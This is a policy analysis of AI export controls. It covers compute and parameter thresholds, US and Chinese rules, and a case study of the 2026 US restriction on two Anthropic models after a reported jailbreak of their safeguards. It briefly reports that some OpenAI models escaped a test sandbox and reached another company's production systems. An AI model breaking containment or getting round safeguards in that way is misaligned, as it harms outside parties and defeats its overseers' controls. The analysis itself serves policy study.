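If Gans is right that some harms appear only in use, effective supervision has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because officials will learn things from real customers that they could not learn from tests. But a dangerous buyer may behave well while being watched, so a trial without incidents is weaker evidence of safety for a sale to a foreign army than for a consumer product.

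### Costs and doubts outside the model

The example assumes the chance of danger is known. In practice, experts may disagree about whether it is 0.5% or 5%. With a perfect evaluation, the better choice in the model is release at 0.5% and restriction at 5%. The OECD points out that waiting can narrow the disagreement, but officials have to decide whether to wait before they know that it will.

Officials can instead ask what would have to be true for a restriction to succeed. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes this approach to slowing AI development. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying progress by more than a year, because a rival could catch up in about that time. Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's scenario, the regulator can meet both limits only if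 the research is at least 57% as productive as the central estimate. The percentage is uncertain because the inputs are forecasters' judgements. But export officials could usefully ask, in the same way, how good an evaluation would have to be, and how soon it would have to finish, for the restriction to be worth imposing.

The model also assumes that lifting a restriction restores everything except the benefit lost during the evaluation. But foreign customers may have turned to a replacement, as the builders of the TaihuLight supercomputer did. A rival government may retaliate by withholding something the restricting country needs. Allies that learn of a restriction only when it takes effect may be less willing to join the next one. These losses can be as hard to reverse as the release of a technology, so not restricting may also have an option value. In the example with the imperfect evaluation,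 further losses of 7.5, less than the 10 already lost to the delay, would cancel the advantage of restricting first.

Finally, officials in the model always release an item that passes evaluation. If they might instead withhold it permanently, restricting first remains worthwhile under a perfect evaluation until the chance of withholding reaches about 37%. Under the imperfect evaluation, a chance of about 11% is enough to make immediate release the better choice.

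## Measurable stand-ins for evaluation: computing power, model size and chips

A government that restricts a technology before evaluating it needs at least a rough idea of how likely the technology is to be dangerous. For a new AI model, officials may not have one. They can instead use a proxy threshold, which restricts every model above a set level of something they know in advance, such as the computing power used to train it. Officials still have to judge the danger, but they do so once for a whole class of models, when they set the threshold.

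A useful proxy has to be measurable early, ideally before the technology is finished. It has to rise with the capability that worries officials, and it has to be hard for a company to lower while keeping that capability. The wavelength range in Wassenaar's night-vision entry does well on all three, because a manufacturer can't move a detector out of the range without changing what it detects. Officials have not found an equally good proxy for AI models.

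### What officials can count

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer. A language model learns from text cut into short pieces called tokens, and a common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. American and Chinese officials have both set thresholds at that number.

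Developers can estimate the number of training operations before they start, since they have to reserve the chips. Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's records. The number of operations tracks capability fairly well among models built at about the same time with similar methods, and less well otherwise. A developer can also easily stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations, because stopping at 9 × 10^25 loses little.

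The number of parameters is easier to check, since anyone with the weights can count them, but it is a poorer guide to capability. Many large models now use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so a developer can make a model much bigger without making it proportionately more capable or more expensive to train.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

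The rule exempted open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download. BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being, and the exemption matched the general exclusion for published information. But the rule could treat two models with the same training and abilities differently if only one was published. It makes some sense not to control weights that are already on the open internet, but the rule also let developers decide whether to publish them in the first place, which can't be undone.

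The Trump administration left the rule alone for nearly four months after taking office in January 2025, though some accounts wrongly date its rescission to that month. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm adds that companies were then unsure whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

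The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by private letter in June 2026. Because BIS never enforced that entry, there is no record of whether a threshold of 10^26 operations would have identified the right models.

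### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, places 23 of the 40 under AI. These concern large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). The public had until 15 November to comment. If the ministries adopt the draft, companies will need a licence to export a restricted technology and won't be able to export a banned one.

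A Chinese magazine article, Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the tests for large models. The draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the world's top ten.

The ranking test comes closest to measuring what officials care about, but nobody can apply it until a model has been built and compared with its rivals. Because rank also depends on other companies' work, a model can drop out of the top ten within months without becoming any less dangerous. A developer might also avoid a high rank by staying out of the comparison. Rong doesn't say whose ranking would count.

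The draft uses performance measures for agents. One entry covers planning technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and a 90% success rate on the steps. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together at once. Establishing most of these figures requires tests, so the entries are closer to an evaluation than the count of operations is. They may still be easy to evade, since a company could sell a version limited to 59 agents.

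The draft also has entries that depend on a model's purpose or training data. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. The restriction could cause defenders the same trouble as Wassenaar's control on intrusion software. According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as core data, whatever the models' size.

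Officials worked on the draft for months, and a lawyer who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that they kept adjusting some of the AI entries as the industry advanced. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the ministries would keep making adjustments, including removing technologies that were no longer advanced. China writes its own catalogue, so it can change a number without waiting for a yearly meeting of 42 governments.

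One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on that date in October.

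Rong traces the new rules partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, and Chinese authorities prohibited the deal the following April. Under the registration duty, officials would learn of such a sale before it happened.

Registration is a milder interim measure than an American is-informed letter, because the exporter has to report the transaction but doesn't need a licence. It also gives officials some of the evidence they lack about who wants the technology and why. By 22 October, six days after the duty began, two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The delay was therefore short, at least for them.

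### Applying the tests to a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the company's Kimi website, 40% above the Chinese size threshold. K3 probably met the ranking test as well. Cui (2026), in *2.8万亿！全球参数最大的开源模型发布*, reported that among the models tested it ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed American models. Meeting either the size threshold or the ranking test would be enough to restrict K3.

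K3 could plausibly be one of the most capable models in the world and still have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It is divided into 896 specialised parts called experts and uses 16 of them for each token, according to ifeng Tech's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). If nearly all its parameters are in the experts, about 50 billion are active for each token. By the rule of thumb above, Moonshot would then have needed some 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about nine times the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models in 2025. This estimate is crude, because some parts of the network work on every token and later stages of training add operations.

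Under the Chinese draft none of this affects the version that Moonshot released. The company published the weights on 27 July, and the announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain. Rong applied the draft to K3 and three other Chinese models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters | Published weights | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Released version exempt |
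| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Exempt, despite ranking in the top ten |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | No | Restricted |

Companies that want to publish restricted AI technology can get an automatic licence, which the Commerce Ministry says it will grant almost as soon as they apply. A developer could therefore release its model to the whole world with hardly any review, but would need an ordinary licence to share it with one foreign partner. The ministry wants the automatic licence to support open-source AI. That may be good industrial policy, but it makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model from an adversary, and the American rule had the same gap.

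The draft also leaves out hosted access, in which customers use a model on its developer's servers without receiving the weights. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the ministry's view that the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, while selling access through an app does not. This distinction is easier to defend because hosted access can be withdrawn.

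### Chips and rented computing

Officials can intervene even earlier, before a model is trained, by restricting the chips that developers use to train and run models. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, their specifications are published, and few companies make the best ones. But harmless and dangerous models need the same chips, so a chip count is an even weaker indicator of danger than a count of operations.

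BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, scores about 15,800. BIS's first rule, issued in October 2022, depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon avoided the rule by offering Chinese customers versions with slower connections but nearly the same computing speed, and BIS adopted TPP a year later to cover them.

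A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. But when a Chinese developer rents computing from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips stay with their owner, and only data and results cross the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November 2026 rule is meant to prevent such workarounds. It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which BIS issued.

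The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental contract. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre passes that threshold later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Centres that were already above the threshold before the rule have 90 days to get one. BIS reviews applications case by case.

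The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. With 16-bit numbers, that much hardware performs at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, and developers rarely get more than about 40% of the maximum in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, so the limit is far below what a developer needs to train a model of the size that the Diffusion Rule covered. The low limit makes more sense given that BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes less hardware. It also makes the rule harder to evade. Finishing the same training in 100 days would take about 39 times the limit, so a customer would have to spread the work over dozens of data centres to keep each one under it. Those centres would have to share work over a network to train one model, and BIS adds together the computing power of centres that do this.

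The same rule also uses the destination as a proxy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The same presumption applies to all other buyers there, whether a hospital in São Paulo or a smuggler's front company, at least until BIS reviews the application.

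### How thresholds go wrong

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Moonshot says that new methods made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its previous model. If that means the same performance for 40% of the computing, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations with the old methods now needs 4 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up. But computing is also getting cheaper, so more developers of harmless models can afford to cross any threshold officials set, which is a reason to raise it. Because these pressures conflict, frequent revisions won't be enough to keep the threshold accurate.

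A developer can also make a model more capable after the main training, for example by letting it use tools, giving it longer to work on each problem or training it further on a narrow task. These steps may add few operations to the total, so a count of training operations alone can't account for them. China's separate entries for agents partly address this problem because they apply to what the finished system can do.

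Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. The new model can acquire much of the stronger model's ability with far fewer operations and parameters. Officials could add the stronger model's operations to the count, but they would first have to identify that model. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign company with hosted access to a restricted model could still train a new model on its answers without receiving the weights.

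Thresholds also restrict uses that nobody is worried about. Online shops and social media companies use large amounts of computing to recommend products and posts, and the November 2026 rule would have covered them if its limit had been based on TPP alone. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because, it said, they "do not pose the same national security threat". BIS needed this brief evaluation to make the proxy workable. The exemption also creates a new way to evade the limit, so officials now have to check that customers who claim to run recommender systems aren't training something else.

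These objections are strong if a threshold alone determines which models may be exported, but weaker if officials use it to choose which models to examine.

### Choosing what to evaluate

The invented numbers from the earlier model of irreversible release show how large the difference can be. In that model, a safe item is worth 110 if officials release it at once and 100 if they evaluate it first, while releasing a dangerous one does net harm of 890. Suppose officials face 1,000 AI models, 50 of them dangerous, and a threshold flags 40 of the dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 safe ones. Suppose also that evaluations are always right and that rivals cannot get the models elsewhere.

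| Policy | Evaluations | Gain over releasing everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| Withhold every flagged model for good | 0 | 14,700 |
| Evaluate flagged models and withhold only the dangerous ones | 230 | 33,700 |
| Evaluate every model | 1,000 | 35,000 |

Officials who use the threshold to choose what to evaluate get 96% of the benefit of evaluating everything with 23% of the work, which matters if only a few people can do the testing. If the threshold were a worse proxy and flagged only 25 of the 50 dangerous models, along with the same 190 safe ones, withholding every flagged model would gain just 1,350. Evaluating the flagged models would still gain 20,350, but officials would have a good reason to test more widely.

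In principle, a licence requirement lets officials examine a particular export before it happens. But if an application states only that a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, they know no more than they did when they set the threshold. To decide the case, they need test results for the model or reliable information about the customer.

Even then, nobody examines the models that fall below the line. In the example, ten dangerous models leave the country unexamined, and distillation and better training methods would tend to raise that number over time. Officials therefore need another way to learn about small models, such as requiring developers to report worrying test results whatever the model's size.

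## The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026

The Commerce Department first put AI models under export control on 12 June 2026, in a private letter to the San Francisco company Anthropic. The letter named two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, rather than setting a threshold. Officials had received a specific warning about the models and acted before anyone had established how serious it was. They lifted the control after 18 days. Much of what they knew at each stage has since become public, which makes this an unusually good case for judging the policy of restricting first and evaluating afterwards.

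### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards to block such work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the company's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

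Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the news reached the government partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

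The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On 12 June officials spent hours pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source says that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

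In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The sentence, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), begins "Until further notice", so the control had no end date. The control expressly covered deemed exports, which meant Anthropic couldn't let its own foreign engineers use the models without a licence.

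Americans needed no licence, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that evening after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the department used a rule about foreigners to take the models off the American market.

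### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests the most advanced AI models, judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The final fix included a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

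Lutnick relaxed the control in two steps. First, on 26 June, he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, states that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the control on Fable 5 remained in place.

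On 30 June a third letter lifted the control on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government, lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

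Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government before widening access to other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign. The government therefore still had a say in who could use the model after the legal control ended.

### A grave flaw or a minor one

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account in a post the day after the letter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined, and that the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly". Rozenshtein reported that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered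 export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable 5.

That would be a serious failure, because Anthropic had justified a public release by arguing that the safeguards kept ordinary users from accessing those abilities. If they didn't, Fable 5 was close to an unrestricted Mythos.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, it said that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company then ran other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the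 same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But she had received the report from Anthropic and hadn't seen any other information the government may have had.

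The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's report demonstrated. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it compared, and other people could repeat much of the comparison. Officials have replied publicly by describing the danger, without giving test results. It is harder to dismiss their wider worry that a determined attacker might use the same weakness to get more out of the model than the few minor vulnerabilities Amazon's researchers obtained. Anthropic answers that the technique reached only tasks that its safeguards block as a precaution, well short of the dangerous ones. An outsider would need the technique, the model and a good deal of time to check that claim.

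The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision". This suggests that Amodei declined to withdraw the model that afternoon, which is different from refusing to repair it, though an official who thought the flaw was an emergency might not have cared about the difference.

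### What officials had evaluated

Officials knew more about what the models could do than about the other three questions that an evaluation has to answer. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Two people close to the company gave different accounts of the government's role in the release. One told Reuters that the government had approved it, as Dawn reported. The other told Axios only that the government had known of the plan and hadn't objected.

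Testing before release couldn't rule out a later jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would probably find some. Anthropic pointed out that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be to justify pulling a model. The NSA could confirm in a day that users could get past the safeguards, but it had no accepted scale for judging how serious this was.

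Officials had less evidence about who would use the models and for what. The letter warned about foreign military intelligence but named no particular user or use. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the letter. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, describe a related dispute over Anthropic's partners. The government had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency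 export controls before Fable 5 came out.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. But the quarrel over partners would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is little evidence of how dangerous Mythos 5 is, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes only to chosen organisations. The risk with Mythos 5 comes from who those organisations are. Officials eventually dealt with that risk by approving a list of them, which they could have done on the first day.

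Whether rivals could get an equivalent elsewhere depends on which ability the government meant to restrict. If it was the ability described in Amazon's report, withholding Fable 5 could achieve almost nothing, because Moonshot's model already offered that ability in Beijing. There may have been no substitute, however, for the full hacking ability of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no national security threat because they didn't reach the bar that Mythos had set. That is a coherent reason for treating Anthropic differently, but it holds only if Fable 5 gives access to Mythos-level abilities, which is disputed.

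Officials learned only by imposing the control whether it would work without doing too much harm. If they had asked Anthropic a few questions beforehand, they would have learned that it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. This was no obstacle if Lutnick wanted the models offline for everybody, but he should then have considered the harm to American users.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no interagency review. According to S&P Global, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to CAISI.

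The order of events is unclear from the testimony. According to news reports, the NSA reviewed the jailbreak before the letter went out, and CAISI was involved mainly in the negotiations that followed. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. But if CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, its assessment seems unlikely to have been the reason for an emergency ban.

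### Speed and breadth

The government moved from a telephone call to a binding restriction in about a day, and the models were offline less than five hours after the letter. By contrast, BIS took almost three years to control gene-design software after naming genetic engineering as a candidate. Export controls can therefore be fast enough for software, at least when one company runs it on its own servers and obeys the order.

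Acting quickly made the controls less precise. The licence requirement applied to Britain as much as to China, whereas even the 0Y521 series exempts Canada. As worded, the requirement would have required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Britain's AI Security Institute further access to a model the institute had just helped test. It also shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw, a risk Rozenshtein warned of in controls on such employees.

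Defenders also lost access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes an open letter of 14 June in which more than a hundred security and technology executives complained that the government had taken the best models away from the people who repair software. Officials had learned to expect this objection from the dispute over Wassenaar's intrusion software entry. They also had a list of the defenders, because they had approved the 111 organisations a few weeks before. Exempting those organisations in the government's first letter would have kept most of the control's effect on rivals. Instead, more than 100 American organisations had to wait two weeks for an exemption, and foreign partners waited longer.

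The shutdown also removed the evidence that officials normally get from domestic use during an export control. With both models off, the government and Anthropic could learn only from laboratory tests and records from Fable 5's first days.

Officials could have left Fable 5 running under closer watch while they investigated, which is the better choice in the model described earlier if little harm occurs in the meantime. Anthropic was keeping customers' data for 30 days to trace jailbreaks, and could have blocked suspicious accounts. If Sacks described the flaw correctly, though, an attacker might have done serious damage within days, and would still have known about any vulnerabilities Fable 5 had revealed. The right decision on 12 June therefore depended on how bad the jailbreak was. Waiting a few days to find out would have been reckless if Sacks was right, but would have done little harm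 if Anthropic was.

### What the lifting undid

The government lifted this control after 18 days, whereas the one on geospatial software had lasted three years. Much of the speed was due to pressure on the government. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and the dispute was still going on when Trump and Amodei went to the G7 summit in France. One source told Axios that the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical issue usually would. A small company that received a similar letter could expect to wait longer.

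Other effects have outlasted the control. Programmers who use Fable 5 get more mistaken refusals, and Anthropic works under commitments whose detailed terms are private. Foreign governments have seen how suddenly access can end. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". In their August letter to the administration, five U.S. senators argued that customers would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one blacklisted Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. They offered no evidence that the shutdown caused the rise, and the shutdown's lasting effect on customers' choices is hard to measure.

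The terms on which officials lifted the ban also cast doubt on their decision to impose it. If they feared that any jailbreak would give foreign spies Mythos's abilities, a patch for one technique didn't remove the danger. Anthropic had said openly that it thought perfect safeguards were impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day. Officials still accepted the patch and promises of cooperation. Either the jailbreak was less alarming than a worldwide ban implied, or they lifted the ban while much of the danger remained.

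A third explanation is that the government wanted Anthropic to be more cooperative. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they bypassed the voluntary review process that Trump had set up on 2 June. On the same day as the partial release of Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without the need for a letter. The control seems to have worked as a way of getting developers to cooperate, but a company's attitude is not evidence that its technology meets the standard in Section 1758.

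### Requests for reasons

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked twelve questions, many of them about evidence, and requested a reply by 26 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The department doesn't appear to have published a reply, but later letters, testimony and news reports contain partial answers.

| What the members asked | What has emerged since |
|---|---|
| What facts support a risk of military-intelligence use? | No specifics; Lutnick later cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" |
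| Which technical evaluations did the department rely on, and who took part? | Kessler pointed to CAISI; press reports point to the NSA; no results published |
| Do other public models have the same capability, and did officials test them all to one standard? | Anthropic's own comparison; no official one |
| Did the developer get the facts and a chance to fix the problem first? | A few hours of calls; the two sides dispute what officials disclosed |
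| What criteria would lead the department to withdraw the requirement? | None published; the 30 June letter refers to Anthropic's commitments |

In August the five senators were still asking for much of this. They wanted to know how the administration would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a repairable vulnerability and a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which officials had already needed to do on 12 June.

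A court might have forced the department to produce its reasons. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA.

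Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of the firm's lawyers complains that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" goes too far, given Amazon's report and the NSA's review, but no judge examined either one. The court also never ruled on whether Section 1758 allows an interim control before a technology has been identified, or on whether a foreigner who uses a model on Anthropic's servers has received an export.

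## What general-purpose AI does to evaluation and to the idea of an export

BIS could finish evaluating peptide synthesizers because they do one job, and officials could specify how much peptide a machine must be able to make to raise concern. A general-purpose AI model has no single job, since the same weights can draft a contract or search a web browser for security flaws, and customers keep finding uses the developer never planned. Officials can test for the abilities that worry them most, but they can't list every use.

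It is also unclear what it means to export such a model. When a customer in Lyon types a question and a server in Oregon sends back an answer, the model itself hasn't moved.

### Why test results go out of date

A model's measured ability depends on how testers run it. A model can usually do more when they give it tools such as a debugger, word the request better or let it work for longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes hacking tests that allow a model 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for a long simulated attack. The institute thinks its results slightly understate what the best open models can do, because its testers didn't try to get the most out of them.

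An evaluation can prove that a model can do a task, but not that it can't, because a model that fails might succeed with other tools or a larger budget. An attacker may have a larger budget, and after the release users can add new tools or, if the weights are public, train the model further. Even a fair evaluation may therefore understate what the same model can do months later.

The danger also depends on where and how a model runs, which a licensing officer cannot learn from test scores alone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had broken out of what it believed was an isolated test environment. They found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) blames the weak isolation and the decision to reduce the safeguards, since the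 models were pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. It concludes that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain capable models.

### Capability, safeguards and uplift

Export officials want to know what a technology can do, who would use it and with what effect, whether rivals can get it anyway, and whether a control would work at an acceptable cost. No single kind of AI test covers all of this.

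A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it, often with its safeguards switched off. If testers run the same evaluation on foreign models, it also helps to show whether rivals can get an equivalent.

A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to make a model do something that its developer tries to block. Amazon's test of Fable 5 in June was one. Such evaluations show what a customer could get from a hosted model, which helps officials judge whether a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks or whether better safeguards would be enough. They matter much less for a model with public weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

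An uplift evaluation compares people who have the model with similar people who have only other tools. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model and 20% complete it with a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points. Such an evaluation comes closest to answering the question about users and effects, although it covers only the kind of user and task in the trial. The trials are slow, and testers have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous tasks. Export officials should want the comparison group to have the best freely available foreign model, because the result would show what a restriction could deny.

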